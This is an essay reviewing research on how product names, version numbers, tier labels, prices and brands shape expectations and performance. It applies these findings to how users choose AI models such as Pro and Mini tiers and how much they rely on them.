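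Across three experiments, people thought that smoother-sounding names better suited jobs calling for honest, emotional, agreeable or open candidates. The researchers reported no such advantage for conscientiousness, the trait they studied that is closest to doing a job carefully. The impressions also seem to be wrong. The researchers had earlier compared the names and personalities of more than 1,000 people and found no sign that people with smoother names, such as Liam, were more agreeable than people with names such as Tate.

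Adding a photograph of each candidate weakened the effect of the name. After people watched a video of the candidate answering interview questions, the sound of the name no longer affected how they judged the candidate's personality. But if people felt that a name suited the person in the video, whatever its sound, they rated that person higher on nearly everything, including warmth and competence. The fitting name may have raised the ratings, or people may have decided that a name suited someone they already liked.

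Reading a chatbot's answers is more like watching a candidate's interview than seeing a name on a list, so the sound of a model's name should matter most when someone first picks a model. But an employer can judge a candidate's manner directly from a video, whereas users often can't tell whether an answer is right. A first impression of a model's ability could therefore last longer than one of its friendliness.

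### An AI coach and an AI expert

The most direct test on AI is Tavallaei Nosratabadi's (2023) doctoral dissertation at Florida International University, *Sounds Like a Friend or an Expert*, which studied names for AI agents that advise customers. The hypothesis was that front vowels suggest warmth and back vowels suggest competence, so an AI coach would do better with a front vowel in its name and an AI expert with a back one.

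Several studies supported this. When the name matched the role, people viewed the agent more favorably, trusted it more and were more likely to follow its recommendation. The benefit came from the match, so the same name could help in one role and hurt in the other. On this account, Claude would sound more like an expert than a coach because it has a back vowel.

The result needs confirmation, because it appears to have no journal version and no replication by another group. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, so a greater willingness to follow advice in general does not demonstrate it. The agent's role also matters, because someone who reads that an agent is an "expert" already has a reason to trust it, and the vowel in its name can only add to that.

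In an earlier experiment, reported in *What's in a Name?*, people choosing an online chat partner tended to prefer invented names like Benoka to ones like Kenoba. The consonants of Benoka start at the lips and move towards the back of the mouth, while those of Kenoba go the other way. The researchers thought that the first movement resembles swallowing and the second spitting. This is evidence about which chatbot people might open, but not about how carefully they would read its answers.

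### Real words bring their own meanings

Yorkston and Menon chose the names Frosh and Frish to avoid existing associations. Before their experiments, they asked 56 people for the first three words that came to mind in response to the names. Frosh and Frish prompted similar numbers of positive, negative and neutral words, from "frosty" and "fresh" to "frog" and "fish", so the experiments could isolate the effect of the vowel. AI users may already know Opus from music, and Claude from a colleague or a painter, so their reactions to these names may reflect those associations as well as the sound.

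Some evidence suggests that sound matters less in real words. In *Is a boat bigger than a ship?*, Sidhu and Pexman (2023) played 80 nouns to 48 students, who had to decide quickly whether the object each one named would fit in a bucket. If vowels influenced them, they should have classified "flea" as small faster than "wasp", because "flea" has a front vowel and "wasp" a back one. They should also have classified "boat" as large faster than "ship". The vowels made no detectable difference, whether students heard the words or, in a second experiment, read them.

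That result may not hold for AI names. People already know how big a flea is, so they don't need the word's vowel as a clue. Someone who sees Opus in a menu for the first time doesn't know how capable the model is, and may look for clues in the name. The experiment also measured how fast people answered, not what they believed. Another study of real words, *Non-arbitrary mappings between size and sound of English words*, did find that people's recognition and memory of a word depend on how typical its form is for the size of the thing it describes.

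The evidence from English vocabulary is also mixed. *Phonological iconicity* reports that Newman did not find his scale of vowels in 350 English words about size, but that other researchers later found some relation in the same data. English speakers do not confuse "small" and "big", even though "small" has a back vowel and "big" a front one, the opposite of what the scale predicts.

First names may keep more of their sound symbolism, since a name like Claude or Renee gives little information about the person who has it. *Names with /i/ Suit Positive Faces* (Körner, Röth and Rummer, 2025) reports two experiments in which 399 people thought of suitable first names for faces. They gave names with an "ee" sound more often to pleasant or likeable faces. The "o" sound made no difference, although the researchers had expected it to. Because participants chose names for faces, the study shows which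 sounds they connect with likeable people, but not whether they would like someone more because of a name.

Luna would be a good name to test on AI models because its first vowel suggests something large, but it means the Moon, which is smaller than the Earth or the Sun. A user who doesn't recognise the Latin might rely more on the vowel and overestimate the model. An experiment could show people identical answers under the names Luna and Lina, and count how many wrong answers they accept under each name.

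## Experiments on version numbers, tier words and price

Version numbers such as 6.1 and 6.2 have an obvious order, whereas a user may need some Latin to see that Astra outranks Sol. Marketing researchers call a name that mixes letters and numbers, such as Audi A4 or GPT-6.2, an alphanumeric brand name, and have studied what buyers infer from the number. Other researchers have tested whether a product's price or brand changes how well people perform with it, as well as what they think of it. Both kinds of research are relevant to tier labels such as Pro and Mini, which rank models as numbers do, often go with different prices, and imply higher or lower performance.

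### Why a higher number looks better

In *The Winning Number*, Pavia and Costa (1993) studied how consumers react to numbers in names. Their focus groups thought such names suited technical, complex and modern products, including sports cars and office furniture, but not lingerie, fur coats or baby clothes. By that standard, they clearly suit AI models. Numbers may also suit some less technical products, since PsyPost's *Numbers in brand names make consumers expect tastier food* describes an effect on food.

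Participants generally took a higher number to mean a better or newer product. One recalled that when Audi replaced its 5000 with a model called the 100, the new car "seemed like a lesser product", and that Saab's move from 900 to 9000 had the opposite effect. With perfume, though, some participants thought a low number, as in Calvin Klein's CK One, made a fragrance seem unique.

Gunasti and Ross (2010), in *How and When Alphanumeric Brand Names Affect Consumer Preferences*, tested whether the number in a product's name also changes what people choose. They asked 51 students to pick one of two Canon cameras and one of two Xerox copiers. Each product was better in one respect and worse in another, and the researchers told the students that everything else, including the price, was the same. When the first camera had the higher number, 64% chose it, compared with 31% when it had the lower one.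 For the first copier, the shares were 55% and 23%.

A second experiment, with 60 students, used products with specifications where lower is better, such as the seconds a printer takes per page. Lower numbers in the names did not attract more buyers.

In the third experiment, 74 students looked at sample pages from two HP printers, one visibly better than the other, and chose which printer they wanted if they won a prize draw. Without model numbers, 23% chose the worse printer. When the researchers called the worse one HP 530 and the better one HP 210, 53% did. The share was 78% among students who had first seen Dell and Epson printers whose higher model numbers did go with better pages, though this further rise fell just short of statistical significance.

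A chatbot's answer is harder to judge than a printed page, so a number might have even more influence on which model people choose. But the students made a single choice between products. Someone who picks GPT-6.2 over GPT-6.1 because of the number may still read each of its answers carefully.

### Who follows the number

Gunasti and Ross expected the inference to depend on a person's need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard. In one experiment, 198 students wrote down their thoughts as they chose. Those with a low need for cognition tended to mention the name earlier.

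Another experiment varied how much 226 students knew about the products. Some saw full specifications. Others saw each option with one specification missing, and some of these students had to guess the missing values before choosing. The table shows the share of students who chose the first of two cameras when its name had the higher number and when it had the lower one.

| What students knew | Low need for cognition | High need for cognition |
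|---|---|---|
| All specifications | 72% and 37% | 45% and 38% |
| One specification missing | 74% and 29% | 50% and 37% |
| One missing, guessed before choosing | 59% and 40% | 63% and 21% |

Students who disliked hard thinking mostly followed the model number even when they had the full specifications. Those who enjoyed it paid the number little attention unless they had to estimate a missing specification. They then used the number to make the estimate, guessing on average that the DC-700MX had 7.3 megapixels, and chose accordingly. Each figure comes from only about 19 students, and the evidence that the groups differed in this way is weak for cameras.

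The researchers also invented a heated jacket called a warmerjack, with meaningless specifications such as "emulsion degree". The higher number attracted both groups, especially students with a low need for cognition. Numbers made no clear difference for jeans and suit coats.

People choosing an AI model usually lack specifications too, because a menu rarely shows how often each model is right about tax law or rashes. Careful people may therefore rely on the name as much as careless ones do, since it is the only information on the screen. Showing them accuracy figures should help, but would probably help less for people who follow the version number anyway.

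Buyers also compare unrelated numbers. *Mere-Alignability of Alphanumeric Brand Names* (Gunasti and Devezer, 2012) found that seeing a Mercedes C350 affected people's choice between a BMW 335i and a BMW 330i. Someone who sees GPT-6.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 side by side might likewise rank them by version number.

Nine studies described in UConn School of Business' *Faculty Research* (2014) found that people preferred names with round numbers, such as Centrum 100 over Centrum 103 for a multivitamin. Shoppers also give extra weight to the first digit of a price, which is why so many prices end in 99. If people read version numbers the same way, going from 5.9 to 6.0 will seem like a bigger change than going from 6.1 to 6.2, regardless of what changed in the model.

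### A discounted drink and fewer solved puzzles

*Placebo Effects of Marketing Actions* (Shiv, Carmon and Ariely, 2005) reports three experiments in which people bought an energy drink that supposedly sharpens thinking, then tried to solve puzzles. People who paid a discounted $0.89 solved fewer puzzles than those who paid the regular $1.89 for the same drink. The researchers attributed this to an unconscious placebo effect, in which a low price leads people to expect less from the drink and then perform worse.

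Rao (2005), in *The Quality of Price as a Quality Cue*, notes that the difference disappeared when the researchers subtly alerted people to the link between price and expected quality. The students who read about Frosh and Frish could also disregard a name when they knew it meant nothing and had attention to spare. A user who stops to ask why "Mini" sounds unreliable may likewise be able to correct for that impression.

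Rao also suspected that people in the discount group might have tried harder, and even done better, if they had been paid for each puzzle. Amar, Ariely and Ofir (2011), in *Brand Names Act Like Marketing Placebos*, paid people according to how well they read printed words in glaring light. People whose sunglasses had a Ray-Ban tag still read faster and made fewer errors than those who wore the same sunglasses with a tag from Mango, a less prestigious brand. This experiment tested brand rather than price, but it suggests that a financial reward does not always remove the effect.

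*If it tastes bad it must be good* (Wright, Hernandez and colleagues, 2013) supports the energy-drink result, reporting similar effects from varying a product's scarcity, packaging, taste or set size instead of its price. *Pricey therefore good* (2023), by contrast, reports six studies with 2,842 people in all, in which higher prices always raised expectations but had no consistent effect on how good people thought the product was, or how much they liked it, once they had tried it. Those studies measured opinion rather than performance, so they do not overturn the puzzle result, but they make it risky to assume that an expectation created by a price will last once people have tried the product.

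### The same putter with a Nike label

Brands can raise performance as well as lower it. In *Performance Brand Placebos*, Garvey, Germann and Bolton (2016) gave people identical equipment with different labels. In three experiments, people putted golf balls from three distances, and in a fourth they wore foam earplugs during a five-question maths test.

| Participants analysed | Measure | Strong brand | No brand | Other brand |
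|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 students | Strokes per hole | Nike 1.91 | 2.49 | Starter 2.36 |
| 101 students | Strokes per hole | Nike 1.71 | 2.14 | |
| 76 health-club members | Strokes per hole | Nike 1.44 | 1.91 | Gucci 2.11 |
| 91 students | Correct maths answers | 3M 2.89 | 2.38 | |

The strong-brand and no-brand groups differed by about 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations (the usual spread between people in a group), which is a large effect for a label. Small samples can exaggerate effects, and in the first two experiments the assistants who counted the strokes knew which label each person had.

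People who used the strong brand felt better about themselves, and in the maths test this was associated with less anxiety and more correct answers. They credited the improvement to their own ability and gave the brand no extra credit. Among the health-club members, those who doubted their putting improved the most. People thought as highly of Gucci as of Nike, but the Gucci brand did not help anyone because they did not expect a Gucci putter to improve their game. A label that suggests better performance, such as Pro, might therefore help users more than one that only sounds prestigious.

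The benefit may depend on what the brand is attached to. In a fifth experiment, 84 students took a short lesson for a business-school admission test, supposedly from either the well-known company Kaplan or an unknown one called Laserprep. The brand made no difference on average, but with the Kaplan label, students who thought stress harmed them got about one more answer right out of five, and students who thought stress helped them got about one fewer.

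Banker, Gosline and Lee (2020) found in *Reversing the Placebo* that a strong brand on training can worsen performance. They gave 134 students a brain-training game and then 24 puzzles of the kind used in IQ tests. Students who thought NASA had developed the game solved 16.7 puzzles on average, compared with 19.4 for those who saw no brand. In a second experiment, 128 people took a tutorial in Na'vi, the language invented for the film *Avatar*. Those whose tutorial had MIT's logo felt better prepared but got 10.4 of 17 questions right on average, compared with 12.3 for those who saw the University of Phoenix's logo. Both differences are about half a standard deviation. A discount on the tutorial made no difference, so there was also no effect of price here.

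Banker and colleagues argue that people treat a branded tool as a helper and a branded lesson as a demanding coach, whose high standards make them anxious. People use chatbots both as tools and for lessons. On this account, the label Pro could reassure someone drafting a letter but make someone learning algebra before an exam anxious.

### Predictions for "Pro" and "Mini"

These experiments most strongly suggest that people will prefer a model called Pro to one called Mini when they have little other information, and sometimes even when the Mini's answers are visibly better. An experiment with three-star and five-star language models comes closer to testing this than the experiments with printers do.

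Any placebo effect should be smaller for chatbots than for energy drinks. Someone who buys an energy drink still solves the puzzles themselves, but a chatbot writes the answer for the user, and changing the chatbot's label does not make that answer more accurate. Expectations can only affect the user's part of the work, such as wording the question or spotting a mistake, which a nervous user might do better if the model is labelled "Pro".

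Pro users might also check fewer answers than Mini users, by the same reasoning Rao applies to cars. In his example, someone who buys a cheap used car expects trouble and drives more carefully, while the owner of a car that seems better drives recklessly. He cites evidence that drivers of cars with air bags made higher injury claims, although riskier drivers may also have chosen safer cars. The Pro label could therefore make users better at spotting errors but less inclined to look for them. The drink and putting experiments cannot show which effect matters more, because participants had no wrong answers to accept or reject.

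Users are often right to expect more from a model labeled Pro. Within one generation of a company's models, a tier label should be a better guide to quality than price is in ordinary shops, because the company ranks the models by what they can do. Rao reports a correlation of only 0.27 between price and quality, so price accounts for about 7% of the differences in quality, and some expensive hot-air popcorn makers are worse than cheap ones. Tier labels are less reliable across generations. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 beat the higher-tier Fable 5.1 on most benchmarks.

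Users may still overestimate the difference in accuracy. Suppose Mini is right 90% of the time and Pro 92%, but a user guesses 90% and 96%, which makes a two-point gap look like six. If, as before, a check takes 2 minutes and a missed error loses 30, both models are worth checking, but this user checks only Mini. Leaving 100 of Pro's answers unchecked loses 240 minutes, while checking them would take 200. On easy questions, where both models might be right 99% of the time, the same user would waste time checking Mini.

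To separate these parts, an experimenter would have to show people identical answers under the two labels and also tell them that both models are equally accurate on the task. Otherwise, participants who trust "Pro" more are making a sensible guess, since they can't know that the labels have been swapped. The camera experiment came close, because the students knew that everything unlisted was the same, and the higher number still raised the first camera's share by 33 percentage points. But neither camera was clearly better, so some students may have used the number only to break a tie. The printer experiment avoided ties, but students may have assumed that an HP 530 had advantages that a sample page could not show.

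## Evidence on names and perceived danger

A name might also affect how dangerous a product seems. Under the rule that checking is worthwhile when (1 − p) × L > c, a user who finds a model risky expects a larger L, the loss from missing an error. Someone who believes a model is right 95% of the time will skip a 2-minute check if they expect to lose 30 minutes to a missed error, but will check if they expect to lose 45. A risky-sounding name could therefore make people more careful even if it doesn't change how accurate they think the model is.

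Psychologists have looked for such effects in the names of food additives, drugs and hurricanes. Some of their best-known results have held up poorly.

### Additives and fairground rides

Song and Schwarz (2009), in *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky*, asked students to imagine reading food labels and to rate how harmful each invented additive was. The researchers had picked the five easiest names to say, such as Magnalroxate, and the five hardest, such as Hnegripitrom, from a list of 16 invented 12-letter names. Other students rated fairground rides with Native American names, either for how likely the rides were to make them sick or for how adventurous they sounded. The table shows the average ratings out of 7.

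| What students rated | Students | Easy names | Hard names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from additives, first experiment | 20 | 3.70 | 4.12 |
| Harm from additives, second experiment | 15 | 3.68 | 4.76 |
| Risk of sickness on rides | 19 | 3.02 | 4.35 |
| Adventure on rides | 16 | 3.06 | 4.04 |

The proposed explanation is based on processing fluency, which here means how easily people read a word. Familiar words are easy to read, so people tend to assume they have seen an easy word before, even when it is new to them. They also tend to think familiar things are safe, so something with a hard-to-read name seems unfamiliar and therefore risky. In the second additive experiment, students also rated substances with hard names as newer (4.72 against 3.69), and this perceived newness accounted for part of the difference in perceived harm.

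Song and Schwarz used the rides to test a rival explanation, that people simply like names that are easy to say. Students expected the rides with hard names to be more sickening but also more exciting. This fits a judgement about risk better than a general dislike, which would have made those rides seem duller as well as more sickening.

The researchers suggested giving hazardous products hard-to-pronounce names so that people would pay closer attention to warnings. If the effect held for names in general, it would also be a reason to give an awkward name to an AI model whose answers need checking.

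### Why ten names were too few

In *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky*, Bahník and Vranka (2017) looked for cases where the effect reversed. People hear more about notorious criminals than about petty ones, so a criminal whose name sounds familiar might seem more dangerous. Bahník and Vranka's early results conflicted, apparently depending on which names they used, so they began to test the names.

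In one experiment, 572 people each rated ten names drawn at random from a pool of 60, ten from Song and Schwarz and 50 new ones. For the old names, each extra point of difficulty on a five-point scale raised perceived harm by 0.48 points. For the new names, the increase was 0.11, which could easily be chance. In a further experiment with 186 people in the Czech Republic, the increases were 0.15 for the old names and 0.03 for 40 new ones. Neither experiment alone showed clearly that the increase differed between old and new names, but the two together did.

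The Czech participants did think that hard-to-pronounce names sounded newer, whether the names were old or newly made. The results therefore supported the first part of the explanation, but not the step from unfamiliar to dangerous.

Another flaw was that all three hard ride names, such as Vaiveahtoishi, were longer than all three easy ones, such as Chunta. Bahník and Vranka had 950 people rate the risk of rides with 200 new names of different lengths. Rides with longer names seemed riskier, and difficulty made no difference once the analysis allowed for length. The effect also disappeared for the six original names, with average risk ratings of 4.51 for the easy ones and 4.43 for the hard ones.

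It may seem odd that a result can repeat reliably with the same names and still be wrong about names in general. Every invented name has its own quirks. Hnegripitrom might remind people of "grip" or of a poison, for reasons unrelated to how hard it is to say. Suppose these quirks typically move a name's rating by 0.5 points (one standard deviation). The average of five hard names will then differ from the average of five easy ones, through quirks alone, by a typical amount of

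0.5 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 0.32 points

The formula does not include the number of participants. Adding participants only measures the quirks of the same ten names more precisely. If difficulty had no effect, a gap as large as the 0.42 points in the first additive experiment would still arise nearly one time in five, even with a million participants. With 25 names on each side, it would arise about three times in a thousand.

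An experiment comparing the AI names Luna and Lina could show that one leads people to accept more wrong answers, but not that the vowel was responsible. That result would be enough for a company choosing between the two names. A researcher who wants to advise every company would need to test dozens of names.

### Drug names and doses

*Fluency of Pharmaceutical Drug Names Predicts Perceived Hazardousness* (Dohle and Siegrist, 2014) reported three experiments in which people judged drugs with complex names to be more hazardous than drugs with simple names, and were less willing to buy the drugs with complex names. The experiments reused names from Song and Schwarz's work, so they are not fully independent support for it, and any quirks in those names could have affected both sets of results.

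*The Dark Side of Fluency* (Dohle and Montoya, 2017) reports two experiments that came closer to measuring behaviour. People chose higher doses of a drug when its name was easy to say, both for themselves and for a child. Choosing too high a dose because a drug's name sounds safe would resemble over-reliance, though no real patient was involved. Dohle and Montoya also disagreed with Song and Schwarz about why easy names seemed safer. They concluded that such names gave people a better feeling, and that familiarity did not explain the result.

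A hard-to-pronounce name may also have advantages. In Cho's *The malleable effect of name fluency on pharmaceutical drug perception* (2015), people's reactions depended on whether they first judged how risky or how advanced a drug was. Hard names could suggest advanced technology as well as side effects, much as rides with hard-to-pronounce names seemed both exciting and sickening. However, Cho used only four names.

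The effect did not appear when the participants were patients. For the doctoral thesis *The Role of Brand Name Fluency*, Wamble (2018) showed 94 people with rheumatoid arthritis either ten easy brand names, such as Velcin, or ten hard ones, such as Quthutix, as if from drug advertisements. The names made no detectable difference to how risky the drugs seemed or to whether patients would ask a doctor for them. With only 94 people split between two groups, the study could have missed a modest effect. The results may also differ because Song and Schwarz's students saw easy and hard names side by side, which draws attention to the contrast, whereas each patient saw only one kind. People choosing an AI model from a menu are more like the students, while people whose employer provides a single model are more like the patients.

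### Believing a claim because of who made it

Of these experiments, the one most like reading a chatbot's answers involves trivia. Newman, Sanson and colleagues (2014), in *People with Easier to Pronounce Names Promote Truthiness of Claims*, told 105 students that some international students had supplied their favourite facts, a few of them wrong. Each claim, such as "Turtles are deaf", appeared beside a name. Some names were fairly easy for the students to say (Andrian Babeshko) and others were hard (Yevgeny Dherzhinsky). The researchers chose easy and hard names from the same parts of the world to reduce differences in the nationality they suggested, and rotated the claims between easy and hard names.

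Half of the claims were true, so the results translate into the two kinds of error.

| Students' errors | Easy name | Hard name |
|---|---|---|
| True claims rejected (under-reliance) | 38% | 46% |
| False claims accepted (over-reliance) | 49% | 45% |

Easy names made students more willing to believe both true and false claims, so they affected both kinds of error. Students judged 56.5% of claims correctly with easy names and 54.5% with hard ones, a small difference. But the study used only eight names of each kind and averaged over them as the additive study did, so it may have the same weakness.

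More recent work has found the effect on trust. In *Mood and fluency*, Löffler, Naber and colleagues (2024) ran six experiments with 1,183 people in total. Participants preferred words that were easy to say and trusted eBay sellers more when the sellers' names were easy to say. Putting people in a good or bad mood did not change this. *Make It Short and Easy* found that simple usernames made sellers seem more trustworthy, beyond the effect of their reputation on the site.

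This influence also seems hard to resist. According to Löffler and colleagues, participants in earlier research who knew about the effect and tried to ignore it were affected as strongly as everyone else. But the students who read about Frosh ice cream could sometimes disregard the name. Telling users not to judge a model by its name may therefore work for only some features of the name.

### When people understand the words

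Ease of pronunciation matters less once a name has a meaning. In *Existing terminology related to antimicrobial resistance fails to evoke risk perceptions*, Krockow, Cheng and colleagues (2023) asked 237 Americans and 924 Britons to rate how much risk they associated with 40 health terms. Six of the terms described nearly the same problem, the spread of microbes that medicines no longer kill. On a seven-point scale, the British average was 4.13 for "AMR", 4.93 for "Antimicrobial resistance" and 5.88 for "Drug-resistant infections". "Cancer" scored highest, at 6.65.

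In this study, by contrast, people who found "Drug-resistant infections" more familiar and easier to pronounce rated it as riskier. This may be because people who know the term are more likely to know what such infections do. The study compared people who already differed in their familiarity with the term, so it can't show what caused the difference in ratings.

Two labels for almost the same threat differed by 1.75 points, more than any difference in Song and Schwarz's experiments. Although "Drug-resistant infections" was the clearest warning, fewer people in the British sample later recognised it as a term they had seen (82%) than recognised "Antibiotic resistance" (91%).

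### Do hurricanes with feminine names kill more people?

In *Female hurricanes are deadlier than male hurricanes* (2014), Jung, Shavitt and colleagues argued that a hurricane's name could increase its death toll. They analysed deaths from 92 hurricanes that struck the United States over more than six decades, scoring each name from masculine to feminine. Storms with more feminine names had killed more people, but only among the most damaging storms, perhaps because precautions matter less in weak ones.

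The researchers also ran experiments in which people expected a hurricane with a feminine name to be less severe and felt less need to prepare. In a University of Illinois press release, the team said they found this even among people who did not say that men and women have different traits.

Critics focused on the analysis of deaths. Malter pointed out that American hurricanes had only female names before 1979, and that older storms may have been deadlier because forecasts and warnings were worse, not because of their names. Jung and colleagues answered in their *Reply to Christensen and Christensen and to Malter* (2014) that the number of years since a storm had no effect in their models. They also found the same pattern in the 54 storms since 1979. That result had just missed statistical significance in the original paper (p = 0.073), but it became significant after they changed how they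 estimated the uncertainty (p = 0.004).

Christensen and Christensen found a second pattern in the same model that seemed to contradict the first. Low air pressure at a hurricane's centre indicates strength, and by that measure feminine names went with more deaths among the weaker storms. They also objected that the model predicted an absurd number of deaths for Hurricane Sandy, and that the main result disappeared when they left out storms that killed 100 people or more. Jung and colleagues replied that the pressure pattern was unreliable, that damage reflects a storm's effect on people better than pressure does, and that the deadliest storms should not be left out because a few disasters always account for many of the deaths.

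They were right that nobody should discard the deadliest storms just because they are extreme. But if a conclusion depends on a handful of storms, it could be due to the names those storms happened to get. The research on additives has the same problem with its invented words.

Bakkensen and Larson raised the most serious objection in *Population matters when modeling hurricane fatalities*. The same storm causes more damage and more deaths on a crowded coast than on an empty one. Damage therefore partly measures how many people were in the way, and using it to predict deaths can distort the apparent effect of everything else in the model, including the name. When they removed damage from the model and accounted for population, the combined effect of the name was no longer distinguishable from zero. They also found no sign that the name was linked to extra deaths when they divided deaths by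 population or by damage.

Jung and colleagues stood by their conclusion in *Reply to Bakkensen and Larson*, conceding in its subtitle only that population "may matter". Still, a result that appears under some reasonable analyses of 92 storms and disappears under others is weak evidence that storm names affect death tolls. The experiments on expectations are separate evidence, and Bakkensen and Larson allowed that people with little information might well judge a storm by its name. People in the path of a real hurricane usually have more information, including forecasts, evacuation orders and their neighbours' behaviour.

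### "Light" cigarettes

Cigarette makers used the words "light" and "low tar" for decades. These cigarettes did give lower tar readings on a machine that smoked every cigarette in the same way. Many had tiny holes in the filter that let in air and diluted the smoke. But smokers covered the holes with their fingers or lips, or took bigger puffs, and so drew in much more tar than the machine measured. Many smokers wrongly believed these cigarettes were safer.

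The European Union banned such descriptors from September 2003, and the United States followed in June 2010. In the International Tobacco Control survey, which repeatedly interviewed smokers in several countries, British smokers' belief in the benefits of light cigarettes fell substantially after the ban and an accompanying public information campaign, then partly recovered. By 2005 the overall change was no greater than in the United States, which had no ban at the time. Packs still differed in colour, so smokers could tell the old varieties apart. After the US ban, Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold.

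Unlike Hnegripitrom, "light" is an ordinary word whose meaning buyers could apply to their health. It also changed what people expected from a product whose harm they could not observe for years, so experience did little to correct those expectations. A chatbot user who never learns which answers were wrong is in a similar position.

### Mythos and Fable

No published study appears to have tested whether the names of AI models make the models sound dangerous or safe. Even if the research on pronunciation were sound, it would be little help with Mythos and Fable, because English speakers can say both names easily.

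A survey about these names today would also measure what respondents had read about the models. News that Anthropic once thought Mythos too dangerous to release may affect people more than the word itself. To isolate the effect of the name, a researcher would need to recruit participants who had not heard of either model, and to test many other names for comparison.

The questions would also need careful wording, because "dangerous" could mean that a model is good at finding ways to break into computers or that it gives bad advice. Someone who takes danger as a sign of ability might raise their estimate of p and check less, while someone who worries about bad advice might check more. A single rating from "safe" to "dangerous" would combine the two meanings.

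"Safe" is similarly ambiguous. Fable's stronger safeguards do not make its answers about tax or medicine more accurate than those of Mythos. Users who took "the safer version" to mean "the version that makes fewer mistakes" would draw the wrong conclusion from a true description, as many smokers did. Researchers could test this by telling people about the safeguards, with and without the two names, and counting how many wrong answers they accept on unrelated subjects.

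## Experiments that change what people are told about an AI system

Researchers can separate the effect of a label from the effect of a product's quality by giving everyone the same AI system and randomly varying only what each person reads about it. Any clear difference in how people treat the system is then probably caused by the wording. Most experiments of this kind have varied a rating, a description or a warning rather than a model's name. Most have also asked people what they thought of the system without testing whether they would accept a wrong answer from it.

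### One model, two star ratings

In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) offered 365 British adults a choice between two language models, both with the invented name GREGALE. One had five stars for performance and the other had three, which made the choice similar to one between tier labels. The participants did not know that the same small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the answers for both.

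The experiment mainly tested whether information about energy use would steer people towards smaller models. For 173 people picked at random, the menu also showed an energy grade from A to G, like those on European household appliances. The five-star model had an F and the three-star model a B. The other 192 people saw only the stars.

| What the menu showed | Chose five stars | Chose three stars |
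|---|---|---|
| Stars only | 183 (95.3%) | 9 (4.7%) |
| Stars and energy grades | 105 (60.7%) | 68 (39.3%) |

When the menu showed energy grades, the share of people who chose the three-star model was about eight times as high, and the odds of choosing it were about 13 times as high (odds ratio 12.89). The paper reports a chi-squared statistic of 269.63, but the published counts give about 65. This statistic measures how far the two groups' choices differ from what chance would produce, and even 65 is much too large for chance to explain, so the conclusion stands.

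The people who saw only stars are the more informative group for understanding the effect of model names. They knew of no other difference between the models, and nearly all of them chose the one with the higher rating. But they gave up nothing by choosing the five-star model, whereas on real menus a higher tier often comes with a higher price, a longer wait or a tighter usage limit. The results with energy grades suggest that many people will accept a lower rating if they see a reason to.

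Everyone then used the model they had chosen and rated it. Klesel and Messer compared the ratings only among the 173 people who had seen energy grades. The table shows the median for each group.

| Measure | Chose five stars | Chose three stars |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 6.00 | 5.33 |
| Perceived quality | 5.33 | 5.00 |
| Number of prompts | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Tokens per prompt | 1,228.5 | 1,220.5 |

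People who had chosen the three-star model were less satisfied and rated its answers worse than those with the five-star model, although both groups had used the same model. Both differences were statistically significant but modest. A randomly chosen person from the five-star group would be more satisfied than one from the three-star group about 63% of the time, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no difference.

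Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect. It fits assimilation theory, whereas the trip-planning experiment by Khadpe and colleagues supported contrast theory.

The ratings do not prove that three stars made the model seem worse, because people chose their own model. The energy grades had more influence on people who cared more about the environment, so the two groups probably differed before they used the models. Environmentally minded people might be harder to please with AI, whatever its rating. Or people who gave up two stars for environmental reasons might have looked for flaws in the model they chose. Assigning the models at random would have removed both possibilities.

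Klesel and Messer also acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the stars from that of the energy grades, because the three-star model always had the good grade and the five-star model the bad one. People who had picked a model graded F might, for example, have rated it highly to justify their choice.

The researchers also left out commercial words such as "pro" and "flash" to avoid influencing people in unintended ways. The experiment therefore shows what effect an explicit rating might have, but a tier label requires more interpretation. Someone may not know that Haiku is the lowest Claude tier, and someone who does may not think of it as three stars out of five.

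The evidence that people prompted the two models equally is weaker than it looks. With groups of this size, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in prompting only if it was about as large as the difference in satisfaction. The measure of prompt length also probably includes text that the participants did not write. It gives 1,220 tokens (words or parts of words) per prompt, or roughly 900 words, and four prompts of that length are too much to type in a session that took ten minutes on average.

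Even an accurate count of prompts would be a poor measure of reliance, because a second prompt might question the first answer or ask for more. Klesel and Messer did not record whether people noticed mistakes, and they warn that the results may not apply to medical, legal or financial questions, where a poor answer has worse consequences.

### Help from an AI that did not exist

The idea that expectations alone can change how people experience AI comes from earlier experiments in which people believed an AI was helping them when none was. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* reports two of these experiments.

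In the first experiment, the researchers analysed results from 255 people who all solved the same puzzles, which involved unscrambling 20 words. They told one group that nothing would adjust the difficulty. Another group read that the puzzles would get easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. A third read that an AI would watch them through their webcam, estimate their stress from their heart rate and facial expressions, and choose puzzles to suit.

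People who believed the simple rule was helping them expected to do better than those with no help, and afterwards they still thought they had. The webcam AI, with its neural network, sounded more advanced but did not clearly raise expectations. Solving rates were close in all three groups: 70.6% with no help, 71.1% with the simple rule and 67.6% with the webcam AI.

In the second experiment, 75 people did 40 puzzles with the webcam AI supposedly switched on and 40 without it.

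| | AI supposedly on | No AI |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles people expected to solve | 24.4 | 21.1 |
| Puzzles they solved | 24.5 | 24.3 |

Participants' forecasts for the AI round were almost exactly right on average, but they underestimated how well they would do alone. Afterwards they still believed they had done better with the AI. People who expected a larger benefit from the AI tended to solve more puzzles in the AI round than in the other (a correlation of 0.28). Strong expectations may have helped, but the researchers did not control how strongly each person believed in the AI, so other differences between people could explain the correlation.

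Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, found something close to the reverse. Their 64 participants saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and said which of two letters it was. An AI supposedly adjusted the pace of the task to their stress, measured by electrodes on their fingers. Half read that the system was reliable and had improved other people's performance, while the other half read that it was unreliable and had worsened people's performance and raised their stress. Everyone did the task once with the AI supposedly on and once with it off.

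People thought they would get more letters right with the AI on, even if they had read the bad description, which the researchers did not expect. Their estimates from before and after the task averaged 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it. They also performed slightly better with it on, answering in 604 milliseconds instead of 611 and getting 90.1% right instead of 89.4%.

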